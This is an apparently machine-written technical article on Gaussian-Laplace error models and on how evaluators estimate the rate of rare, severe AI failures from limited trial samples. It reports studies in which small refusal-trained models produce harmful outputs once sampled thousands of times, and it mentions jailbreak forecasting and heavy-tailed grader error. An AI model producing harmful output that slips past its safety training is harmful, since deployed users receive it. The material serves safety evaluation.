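# Gaussian-Laplace error models and the sampling of rare severe failures in AI evaluation

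## What does an evaluation sample tell us about rare severe failures?

An error model describes how measurements scatter around a central value. The most common one uses the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which large deviations are extremely rare. A Gaussian-Laplace model adds a second, independent source of scatter that follows the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose sides fall away exponentially. The combined scatter looks Gaussian near the centre and exponential far from it, so measurements close to the average may give little sign that extreme values are more common than a bell curve implies.

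Before an AI language model is released, testers score its outputs on a limited set of inputs and use those scores to estimate how often it will do something seriously harmful in public use. The failures that worry them most may be too rare to appear in the test. Any estimate of how often those failures will occur rests partly on the observed scores and partly on an assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the observed range.

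### Trials, scores and thresholds

A trial is one scored run of a model on one input. Both the input and the output are random, because the evaluator samples the input from a larger population and the model samples its output from the many it could give. A person or a second model gives the output a severity score, with higher scores for worse outputs. Evaluators set a threshold in advance, and any output that scores above it is a severe failure.

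*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of this kind. Its judge, taken from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, gives every output a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the paper counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Because the scale has only five values and a maximum of 1, it can't measure how often the model does worse than a 1. A finer, open-ended scale is better suited to discussing extremes.

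Suppose a company runs an assistant through 10,000 trials and counts any output with a severity score above a threshold of 50 as a failure. The scores average 20, with a standard deviation of 10 (the standard deviation measures typical distance from the average). Fourteen outputs exceed the threshold, by 3.5 points on average, and the worst scores 60. The observed failure rate is 0.14%.

That observed rate estimates an exceedance probability, which is the chance that one trial scores above a given threshold. The company cannot observe this probability directly. The exceedance probability at 50 is the assistant's true failure rate, and at 80 it is the chance of an output much worse than any in the sample. That chance can be above zero even though none of the 10,000 trials reached 80.

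### Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions

A probability density is a curve, and the area under it between two scores is the probability that a trial lands between them. For a Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ the density is

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

The distance from the mean appears squared, so going twice as far out makes the exponent four times as large. An exponential variable takes only positive values, and the distance appears unsquared:

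f(x) = exp(−x/b) / b, for x ≥ 0.

The constant b is the scale, and it equals both the mean and the standard deviation. The Laplace density sets two exponential curves back to back around a centre μ,

f(x) = exp(−|x − μ|/b) / (2b),

and has a standard deviation of about 1.41b.

The upper tail of a distribution is the part far above the centre, which is where the worst scores lie in this case. Its shape is the way the probability of exceeding a threshold falls as the threshold rises. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation 16% of the time, by more than two 2.3%, by more than three 0.13% and by more than four 0.003%. Each additional standard deviation divides the probability by a larger number, about 7, then 17, then 43. For a Laplace variable with the same standard deviation, each one divides it by about 4.1. The Laplace variable is therefore 55 times as likely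 as the Gaussian to exceed its mean by more than four standard deviations, although it is less likely to exceed it by more than one, at 12%.

### Averages and confidence intervals

Evaluation reports often use Gaussian formulas because of the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately Gaussian, whatever the shape of that distribution. The standard deviation of the average, called its standard error, is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the square root of the number of draws. The theorem applies to averages and totals, so running more trials does not make the distribution of individual severity scores any more Gaussian.

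If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, which is a fixed property of the assistant such as its mean score or failure rate. The interval is not a range that holds 95% of the outputs, and it sets no limit on the worst one. In the running example, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 19.8 to 20.2, while single outputs score as high as 60.

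### Three questions about one sample

People use the phrase "Gaussian confidence interval" for answers to three different questions: how precisely the company knows the mean score, how precisely it knows the rate of failures above the threshold, and how often outputs will be worse than any it has seen.

The standard error of the mean is 10/√10,000, or 0.1, so the 95% interval is 20 plus or minus about 0.2. This margin depends only on the standard deviation and the number of trials, so a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation would give practically the same interval. The argument would fail only if the tail were heavy enough to make the variance infinite, and exponential tails are much lighter than that. But the mean is a poor guide to severe failures. If each of the fourteen worst outputs had scored 50 points higher, the mean would have risen by only 0.07, well within the 0.2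 margin of error.

To estimate the failure rate, the company records only whether each output failed, so a score of 51 counts the same as a score of 500. If the trials are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, and only the true failure rate p is unknown. The standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of trials. For 14 failures in 10,000 trials, the usual Gaussian formula gives a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.21%. The shape of the tail affects p, but for a given p and n it doesn't affect how precisely the count measures p. The Gaussian formula becomes inaccurate when there are very few failures, whether or not the tail is heavy. Dependence between trials is a separate problem, since 10,000 runs on 100 inputs provide less information about inputs in general than one run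 on each of 10,000 different inputs.

The company's sample of 10,000 contains no scores above 80, so it can't estimate their probability by counting. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, the company can say only that the probability of a score above 80 is unlikely to be more than about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no such score only 5% of the time. To say anything more precise, the company has to extend a curve past its data, and the answer depends on which curve it chooses.

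Take a Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 10. It predicts 13.5 scores above 50 in 10,000 trials, and the company saw 14. A score of 80 lies six standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian puts the chance of exceeding it at about one in a billion. Now suppose instead that the tail beyond 50 is exponential. The natural choice for its scale is the average overshoot of 3.5 points, and the exceedance probability at 80 becomes

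0.0014 × exp(−30/3.5) ≈ 0.00000027,

or about one in 3.8 million, some 270 times the Gaussian figure. The fourteen failures cannot settle which curve is right. Under the Gaussian the average overshoot should be 2.8 points, and with so few observations an average of 3.5 is well within the play of chance. An analyst who prefers the Gaussian and one who prefers the exponential can agree completely on the intervals for the mean and for the failure rate at 50, and still disagree by a factor of hundreds about scores above 80.

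Forecasts of this kind need a quantity that varies continuously, because a test in which every output passes doesn't show how close any of them came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query draws a given unwanted behaviour from a model that samples its output. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will pass a single trial almost every time. One forecasting task they describe is to predict whether any of 100,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) will succeed, when the tester has only 100 that failed.

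### From thousands of trials to billions of queries

Failures too rare to appear in testing matter because models receive far more queries in use. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day. Testers often worry, rightly, that real users will ask different things from those in the test set, but even a perfectly representative test can miss these failures because it is too small.

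*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI's own researchers, gives an exact count of ChatGPT messages, averaging 2,627 million a day in the week to 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count covers consumer plans but not business, enterprise or education accounts. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. In September 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that OpenAI's products had more than one billion weekly users. In November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. If each user still sends about 26 messages a week, as in July 2025, the daily total is now around four billion.

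If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, a 10,000-trial evaluation has a 99% chance of finding no failures, while 2.6 billion messages a day would produce about 2,600 failures a day. Angell and colleagues use the same failure probability with a million queries a day, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none. Their footnote equates this chance with the average, an approximation that holds only when the average is well below one.

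Multiplying a test result by total traffic can also overstate the number of failures. A benchmark such as StrongREJECT consists entirely of harmful requests, whereas Chatterji and colleagues classify nearly 80% of ChatGPT use as practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. If the assistant in the running example was tested on dangerous requests, and one message in 10,000 is such a request, there would still be about 260,000 of them a day at the volume of June 2025. An output scoring above 80 would then appear about once in ten years with the Gaussian tail and about once a fortnight with the exponential tail.

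Failures absent from a small test have appeared in a larger one. Angell and colleagues gave 313 StrongREJECT queries, without jailbreaks, to five small models trained to refuse harmful requests. They first took one output per query, generated by taking the most probable next token (a fragment of text) at each step. They then randomly sampled 10,000 outputs per query and recorded the share of queries that produced at least one harmful output.

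| Model | Harmful in the single output | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the percentage of queries that produced at least one harmful output in 10,000, so it is not a failure rate. A user who sends a query with only one such output will nearly always get a refusal. The percentages also come from small models and don't carry over to the leading systems of 2026. But the experiment kept the same queries and judge, and most of the increase comes from repeating the queries more often. Repetition also changed how the models compared. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were both at 1.6% on single outputs but ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

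## What distribution results from adding Gaussian and exponential errors?

In the running example, one forecast for scores above 80 assumed a Gaussian tail and the other an exponential tail, but a severity score may contain both kinds of error. Many small influences, such as the wording of a request and chance in sampling, can add up to a roughly Gaussian error, while one further influence, the exponential error, is usually small but occasionally very large. If the two errors are independent and we know the scale of each, we can calculate the distribution of their sum by integration.

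### The one-sided case

Adding an independent exponential variable with scale b to a Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ produces an exponentially modified Gaussian distribution. Chemists fit this distribution to peaks in chromatography, which separates the compounds in a mixture, and psychologists fit it to reaction times, which have a long tail of slow responses. In stochastic frontier analysis, a method for estimating how efficiently firms produce, economists use the Gaussian part for random noise and the exponential part for inefficiency, which shifts results in only one direction.

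To find the density at y, consider every way of reaching that total. If the exponential part equals x, the Gaussian part must equal y − x. The density adds up the products of the two densities over all positive x:

f(y) = ∫₀^∞ (1/b) exp(−x/b) · exp(−(y − x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dx.

Write d = y − μ for the distance from the Gaussian centre. The two exponents together are −x/b − (d − x)²/(2σ²), and completing the square in x turns them into

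−(x − (d − σ²/b))² / (2σ²) − d/b + σ²/(2b²).

Only the first term contains x. It is the exponent of a Gaussian curve centred at d − σ²/b with standard deviation σ, and the area under that curve for positive x is Φ(d/σ − σ/b), where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The density is therefore

f(y) = (1/b) exp(σ²/(2b²) − d/b) Φ(d/σ − σ/b).

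The survival function S(y) is the exceedance probability at threshold y. The total can exceed y because the Gaussian part does so alone, or because the Gaussian part stops short at some value z and the exponential part covers the gap, which has probability exp(−(y − z)/b). Adding up the second possibility over all z below y involves the same completed square:

S(y) = 1 − Φ(d/σ) + exp(σ²/(2b²) − d/b) Φ(d/σ − σ/b).

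### The two-sided case

Because the Laplace density is two exponential curves back to back, a Gaussian plus a Laplace variable is an exponentially modified Gaussian half the time and the mirror image of one the other half. Reed (2004), in *The Normal-Laplace Distribution and its Relatives*, gives this decomposition, and with it the Gaussian-Laplace density needs no new integral:

f(y) = (1/(2b)) exp(σ²/(2b²)) [exp(−d/b) Φ(d/σ − σ/b) + exp(d/b) Φ(−d/σ − σ/b)].

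The survival function is

S(y) = 1 − Φ(d/σ) + ½ exp(σ²/(2b²)) [exp(−d/b) Φ(d/σ − σ/b) − exp(d/b) Φ(−d/σ − σ/b)].

If σ² = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the Laplace part has variance 2b² = 0.5, the same as the Gaussian part, and the total has variance 1. For these values, the table compares the total's chance of exceeding its centre by various distances with the chances for a pure Gaussian and a pure Laplace variable of the same variance.

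| Standard deviations above centre | Gaussian | Gaussian-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 14.7% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.45% | 2.96% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.337% | 0.718% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.046% | 0.175% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.00084% | 0.0103% |

The probability that the summed error exceeds one or two standard deviations is within 8% of the probability for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. At four standard deviations it is 14 times as high, and at six it is about 8,500 times as high.

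### Variance, cumulants and excess kurtosis

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. Each cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of the variables' cumulants. A Gaussian's later cumulants are zero, so in a sum they come entirely from the exponential or Laplace part. For r above 1, the r-th cumulant of an exponential variable with scale b is (r − 1)! bʳ. A Laplace variable is the difference of two independent exponential variables with the same scale, so its odd cumulants are zero and its even ones are twice those of the exponential.

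| | Exponentially modified Gaussian | Gaussian-Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ + b | μ |
| Variance | σ² + b² | σ² + 2b² |
| Third cumulant | 2b³ | 0 |
| Fourth cumulant | 6b⁴ | 12b⁴ |
| r-th cumulant, r > 2 | (r − 1)! bʳ | 2(r − 1)! bʳ if r is even, otherwise 0 |

Excess kurtosis, the usual single-number measure of tail weight, is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance. It is 0 for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace and 6 for an exponential variable. Let w be the Laplace share, the fraction of the total variance that comes from the Laplace part:

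w = 2b² / (σ² + 2b²).

The excess kurtosis is 12b⁴ over the squared variance. Since w² is 4b⁴ over the squared variance, the excess kurtosis equals 3w². In the one-sided case, it is 6 times the square of the exponential part's share. Because the share is squared, a small Laplace part barely changes the kurtosis. For example, w = 0.5 gives an excess kurtosis of 0.75, but w = 0.1 gives only 0.03.

### The crossover point

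On a logarithmic scale, the Gaussian density falls with slope d/σ², which steepens with distance, while an exponential density always falls with slope 1/b. The slopes are equal at

d = σ²/b,

which is the crossover point. Beyond it the exponential component decays more slowly than the Gaussian one and governs the tail. The same distance appears in the formula for the density, where the factor Φ(d/σ − σ/b) equals one half at d = σ²/b. The change is gradual. The factor is 0.84 at a distance σ past the crossover and 0.98 at 2σ, and from there on the curve is practically exponential.

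The crossover lies (1 − w)√(2/w) total standard deviations from the mean. A smaller Laplace share w moves the crossover farther out, where a sample contains few or no scores. The next table gives the crossover for several Laplace shares in the running example, which has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Laplace share w | Crossover (standard deviations) | Excess kurtosis | Expected scores above 50 in 10,000 trials | Chance of a score above 80 |
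|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 13.5 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 14.5 | 1 in 112 million |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 17.3 | 1 in 6.4 million |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 33.7 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 71.8 | 1 in 9,700 |

The company saw 14 scores above 50. That count fits a share of 0.5 poorly but is compatible with shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, since chance alone moves such a count by about four either way. Yet the chance of a score above 80 differs by a factor of about 160 between a share of 0 and a share of 0.2.

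### The height of the tail, and misprints in the literature

Reed's general version lets the two sides decay at different rates, α above the centre and β below it (the symmetric case has α = β = 1/b). Its density is

f(y) = αβ/(α + β) · [exp(α²σ²/2 − αd) Φ(d/σ − ασ) + exp(β²σ²/2 + βd) Φ(−d/σ − βσ)].

As y grows, the first Φ approaches 1, and the second term shrinks at a Gaussian rate and drops out. Putting y − μ back in place of d leaves

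f(y) ≈ αβ/(α + β) · exp(αμ + α²σ²/2) · exp(−αy).

Far into the tail, dividing the density by α gives the exceedance probability. The Gaussian part raises the tail's height by a factor of exp(α²σ²/2), which is 2.7 when σ² and b are both 0.5, but does not change how fast the tail decays.

Some published versions of these constants are wrong, so anyone who copies them should check them. Reed's 2004 draft prints the constant for the upper tail as α exp(ασ + α²σ²/2), which has σ where μ belongs, lacks the factor β/(α + β), and contradicts the density a few pages earlier. For σ² = b = 0.5 and μ = 0, the printed value is about eight times too large, and so is any tail probability calculated from it. *The Double Pareto-Lognormal Distribution* (Reed and Jorgensen, 2000; journal publication 2004), which introduced the distribution, has μ in the right place but also omits β/(α + β), which doubles the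 tail in the symmetric case. One of its two formulas for the cumulative distribution has a plus sign where the other has a minus, and the plus sign makes the lower-tail probabilities negative. Díaz-Francés and Montoya (2008), in *Correction to "On the linear combination of normal and Laplace random variables"*, found errors that also produce negative probabilities in another author's formulas for a Gaussian plus a Laplace variable.

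Reed's text also swaps the tails, assigning α to the left and β to the right, although α governs the right tail in his density. R Documentation's *dist.Normal.Laplace*, the manual page for a widely available software package, repeats the swap. An evaluator who followed the swapped description could put the heavy tail on the side of the harmless scores. R Documentation's *Normal Laplace Distribution*, the manual for a different package, prints the Laplace density with β on both sides, so the area under the curve is 2α/(α + β), which equals 1 only when α = β.

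Amini and Rabbani published a correction to Reed's paper in *Letter to the editor* (2017). Some doubt about the formulas must have remained, because Grbac and Galinac Grbac wrote another *Letter to the editor* (2023) to settle whether the original density and cumulative distribution were right. The constant can be derived algebraically without either letter. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026), a study of the sizes of ancient Japanese burial mounds, derives both functions in full, and its results agree with the constant above. The constant can also be checked by simulating a few million Gaussian-Laplace variables, each the sum of a Gaussian draw and an exponential draw minus a second exponential draw, which will reveal an error by a factor of two.

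### Why the tail bends down to a straight line

A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a downward parabola and that of an exponential density is a straight line, so both densities are log-concave. The density of the sum is also log-concave, and the proof uses one short lemma.

If q is a positive log-concave function with a finite integral, then G(y), the area under q to the right of y, is also log-concave. The ratio G(y)/q(y) equals the integral of q(y + x)/q(y) over all positive x. Because log q is concave, each of these ratios stays level or falls as y increases, and so does their integral. The slope of log G is −q(y)/G(y), so it never increases with y, which means G is log-concave. Applying the same result to q(−y) shows that the area to the left of y is log-concave too.

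Now start with a Gaussian density g and add an exponential variable. The density of the sum is

(1/b) exp(−y/b) × (the area under g(t) exp(t/b) to the left of y).

The function g(t) exp(t/b) is log-concave, because multiplying by exp(t/b) adds a linear term to the logarithm. By the lemma, the area is also log-concave, and the factor in front adds another linear term, so the density of the exponentially modified Gaussian is log-concave. Subtracting a second exponential variable gives a Gaussian-Laplace variable, and the mirror image of the same step shows that its density is log-concave too. Applying the lemma again, with q as the density, shows that the survival function is log-concave.

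The review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) proves that a sum of independent log-concave variables is log-concave. *Mixed-Effects Models Using the Normal and the Laplace Distributions* (Geraci, 2017) applies this result to all four combinations of two variables that are each Gaussian or Laplace.

A plot of log S against the threshold therefore bends downward and straightens into a line of slope −1/b. In the example with σ² = b = 0.5, the exceedance probability falls by a factor of 3.4 over the first standard deviation above the centre, 6.0 over the second, 7.3 over the third and 7.39 over the fourth. These factors approach e² ≈ 7.39.

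A straight line drawn through two points on the log-survival curve and extended to higher thresholds lies on or above the curve, so under this model it gives an upper bound on the probability of a more severe failure. For example, a line through the points at one and two standard deviations overstates the probability at six standard deviations by a factor of 2.2. The bound depends on the model because log-concave tails are never heavier than exponential. If the real tail follows a power law, in which each doubling of the threshold divides the probability by a fixed number, the line will eventually lie far below it.

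### How a process can produce this distribution

Reed and Jorgensen developed the model to explain incomes. They assumed that the logarithm of a person's income starts from a Gaussian distribution and then follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. In a population that grows at a steady rate, the time people have been earning is roughly exponentially distributed. The logarithm of current income then has the Gaussian-Laplace distribution, and income itself has a power-law tail. They also fitted the model to the sizes of towns, oil fields and particles, and to changes in share prices.

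The Laplace part comes from the random stopping time. After a fixed time t, a walk without drift has moved by a Gaussian amount with variance s²t, where s measures the size of its steps. The characteristic function of that movement, a transform that identifies a distribution uniquely, is exp(−s²u²t/2). If the walk stops at a constant rate λ, averaging over the stopping time gives

λ / (λ + s²u²/2) = 1 / (1 + b²u²), with b = s/√(2λ),

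which is the characteristic function of a Laplace variable with scale b. A few walks last much longer than the rest, and these produce the extreme values.

A similar process could occur in a conversation with an assistant. If each turn makes the assistant's behaviour slightly better or worse at random, and each turn has the same chance of being the last, the final severity would have roughly Laplace scatter added to its initial scatter. This result depends on the chance of stopping being constant. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* notes that if stopping becomes more likely the longer a process has run, the tail becomes thinner and more rounded. A limit on conversation length would have a similar effect.

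### A sum of errors and a mixture of populations

A sum and a mixture can both have an exponential tail, but they behave differently. In a sum, every trial contains both errors, whereas in a mixture each trial belongs to one of two populations, such as ordinary requests and a rare type of request that the assistant handles badly.

Suppose 99% of trials have Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1 and the other 1% have Laplace scores with scale 1, all around the same centre. Raising the threshold from one unit above the centre to two divides the exceedance probability by 6.8, and the next four one-unit steps divide it by 14.6, 12.9, 3.6 and 2.7. On a log scale, the tail first steepens, as a Gaussian tail does, then flattens as the Laplace trials come to account for most exceedances. A Gaussian-Laplace sum can't flatten this way, because its log-survival curve never bends upward. Extending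 a straight line from the steep stretch would badly understate the risk farther out.

In a sum, σ and b determine both the middle of the distribution and the height of the tail, so ordinary scores carry some information about extreme ones. In a mixture, the height of the tail depends on how common the rare population is, and ordinary scores may carry almost no information about a population that makes up one trial in 100,000. Testers who identify the bad type of request in a mixture can sample it directly, and developers can fix it, whereas in a sum every trial is exposed to the Laplace error.

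The word "mixture" is also used where there are no separate populations of inputs. The Gaussian-Laplace density is formally an equal mixture of two densities that differ only in the sign of the Laplace part. Similarly, Geraci represents a Laplace variable as a Gaussian whose variance is random and exponentially distributed.

### Adding many such errors

The sum of two independent Gaussian-Laplace variables is not Gaussian-Laplace, because it contains two Laplace parts. It belongs to a larger family, which Reed calls generalized normal-Laplace, that replaces the exponential variables with gamma variables. A gamma variable with shape n is the sum of n independent exponential variables with the same rate. Adding n independent Gaussian-Laplace variables with the same distribution multiplies both the variance and the fourth cumulant by n, so the excess kurtosis falls to 3w²/n, where w is the Laplace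 share of the variance. If w is 0.5, the excess kurtosis is 0.75 for one score and 0.03 for the total or average of 25 scores.

Reed applied the larger family to share prices. He chose parameters that give daily price changes an excess kurtosis of 4.68, close to the 4.73 he calculated from 929 price changes for IBM. He then used the model to price options, which are rights to buy a share later at a fixed price, and compared the results with the standard formula, which assumes Gaussian changes. When the fixed price equals the current share price, the standard formula's price was about 1.5% higher than the model's at ten days, 0.5% at thirty and 0.3% at sixty. The gap shrinks because the price change over a longer period is the sum of more daily changes, which brings it closer to a Gaussian.

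The extreme tail of the total of n variables still decays exponentially, as yⁿ⁻¹ exp(−y/b), with the same scale b as a single variable. But the number of standard deviations of the total at which this tail begins grows in proportion to √n, so the tail has no practical effect on an average over thousands of trials.

### Which part causes an extreme score?

The completed square from the one-sided derivation also shows how an observed total divides into its two parts. If the total lies at distance d, the exponential part follows a Gaussian curve centred at d − σ²/b with standard deviation σ, cut off at zero. Far out the cut-off hardly matters, so the exponential part averages d − σ²/b, and the Gaussian part averages σ²/b, however large the total is. In the symmetric case the Gaussian part's exact average is

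(σ²/b) · (A − B)/(A + B),

where A and B are the two terms inside the square brackets of the density. The ratio is never above 1, so the average contribution of the Gaussian part never exceeds the crossover distance. Reed and Jorgensen give an equivalent formula, which they use when fitting the model.

With σ² = b = 0.5 the averages are as follows.

| Total above centre | Gaussian part | Laplace part | Each part, if both were Gaussian with equal variance |
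|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3 |

The two parts have the same variance, so the difference comes from their shapes. Past the crossover distance, adding a unit to the Gaussian part lowers the probability more than adding a unit to the Laplace part. The most likely way to reach a large total is therefore for the Gaussian part to contribute up to that distance and the Laplace part to contribute the rest. When both parts are Gaussian, each additional unit from either part lowers the probability more than the one before it, so the most likely way to reach a large total is for them to share it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that independent Gaussian parts divide a large total in proportion to their variances.

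Tweedie's formula gives the same split. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* uses it to correct genetic studies, in which the most striking measured effects tend to be overestimates. If an observation is a signal plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², the expected signal equals the observed value plus σ² times the slope of the log density at that value. In a Gaussian-Laplace tail the slope is −1/b, so the correction is −σ²/b at every large value.

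Whether the worst scores in an evaluation are mostly false alarms or mostly real failures depends on which part is the grader's error. Suppose the Laplace share in the running example is 0.5, and one output scores 80, which is 60 points above the mean. On average, 10 of those points come from the Gaussian part and 50 from the Laplace part. If the Laplace part is grader error, the output's true severity is about 30, give or take 7, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold of 50 is about 0.2%. If the Laplace part is true severity and the grader's error is Gaussian, the true severity is about 70, and the output is almost certainly a severe failure.

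Evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. Geraci distinguishes a model with Gaussian differences between subjects and Laplace noise from one with the roles reversed, and the total has the same form of density in both. Telling them apart requires repeated measurements, such as several independent gradings of the same output. Averaging these gradings also reduces the problem. If the Laplace part is grader error and the score of 80 is the average of five independent gradings rather than one, the expected true severity rises from about 30 to about 60.

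*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about what a very high score implies about the true value when the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If the error has a tail much heavier than exponential, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value at extreme scores is no better than the overall average. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the score increases. An exponential error meets neither condition. With a Gaussian true value, the expected true value rises above the average and then levels off at the crossover distance.

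There is little direct evidence on the error tails of automated graders. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (a model trained to score text by how much people would prefer it). Its scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately Gaussian, while its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens had heavier tails than a Gaussian. These are distributions of the whole score, not just its error, so they are only weak evidence about how the error is distributed. The model is also small and old by the standards of 2026.

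The split also assumes that grader error is independent of true severity, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate the effect of dependence when both parts are Gaussian. If true severity has variance 0.5 and grader error has variance 0.25, true severity accounts for two-thirds of a very high score when the two are independent. If the grader tends to underrate the worst outputs, so that the covariance is −0.2, the fraction rises to 86%.

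## How does the tail shape change the number of trials needed?

The number of trials an evaluator needs for a good chance of seeing a severe failure before release depends on p, the probability of exceeding the chosen threshold. The shape of the tail matters only because it determines p. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) points out that the accuracy of plain random sampling does not depend on the dimension or geometry of the set of inputs that cause failure.

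### The detection formula

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chance C of seeing at least one failure, this probability must be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p) gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3.0/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. A failure with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials to find with 95% confidence.

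*A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015), by Viechtbauer and colleagues, addresses the same problem for pilot studies, which researchers run to find unforeseen difficulties such as questions that participants misread. If a problem affects 5% of participants, a pilot with 59 people will find it with 95% confidence. Finding the same problem with 99% confidence takes 90 people, and finding a 1% problem with 95% confidence takes 299. In the first example, the problem's frequency and the chance of missing it are both 5%, so these separate quantities are easy to confuse. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, which uses the formula to plan a pilot survey, defines p as "Problem probability or significance level".

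The formula also gives the chance that a test of a given size will miss a failure. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that language models recognise but fail to produce, draws 20 random samples per word. A word that the model would produce on 10% of draws is absent from all 20 samples 12% of the time, and 29 samples would reduce that to 5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model. A test of that size would find no failures 6% of the time if the true failure rate were one in 1,000, and about 76% of the time if it were one in 10,000. Solving the same equation for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* does for clinical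 trials.

The formula uses one p for every trial, although some prompts cause failures far more often than others. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives each prompt its own failure probability. The formula still works if every trial uses a freshly sampled prompt, because p is then the average over prompts, but it can overstate the chance of finding a failure if trials repeat the same prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts fail on a tenth of their runs and the rest never fail, so the average is 0.001. Running 3,000 different prompts once each has a 95% chance of finding a failure, but running ten prompts 300 times each has less than a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is a prompt that can fail.

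### Trial counts for two distributions with the same variance

We again compare the Gaussian with the Gaussian-Laplace distribution that has equal shares of variance from its two components (σ² = b = 0.5). Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so thresholds are in standard deviations. The table converts their exceedance probabilities into the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one score above the threshold.

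| Threshold | Probability, Gaussian | Probability, Gaussian-Laplace | Trials, Gaussian | Trials, Gaussian-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 0.0250 | 0.0264 | 119 | 112 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00337 | 2,220 | 888 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00046 | 94,600 | 6,570 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.000062 | 10.5 million | 48,500 |
| 6 | 0.00000000099 | 0.0000084 | 3.04 billion | 359,000 |

At 1.96, the threshold behind the usual 95% interval, the two counts differ by only 6%, but farther out they separate quickly. (Below about 1.8 standard deviations the order reverses, because the Gaussian-Laplace distribution has fewer moderately high scores.)

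The gap widens because the Gaussian count grows faster. Far into the tail, at a threshold of t standard deviations, the Gaussian-Laplace count is approximately 2.2 exp(2t), so each additional standard deviation multiplies it by 7.4. The Gaussian count is approximately 7.5t exp(t²/2), and because t is squared in the exponent, each additional standard deviation multiplies the count by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is 110 from four standard deviations to five, and 291 from five to six.

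An evaluator with a fixed number of trials can calculate the highest threshold that at least one score will pass with 95% probability. With 10,000 trials, this threshold is 3.4 standard deviations under the Gaussian and 4.2 under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution. With a million trials, the thresholds are 4.5 and 6.5, and with 100 million they are 5.4 and 8.8. Each hundredfold increase in trials adds 2.3 standard deviations under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution, but a shrinking amount under the Gaussian.

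### Why a heavier tail makes failures easier to find

At a fixed high threshold, a heavy tail makes severe failures more common, so they take fewer trials to find. They are also more common in deployment. In a billion uses, scores would exceed six standard deviations about once under the Gaussian and about 8,350 times under the Gaussian-Laplace distribution.

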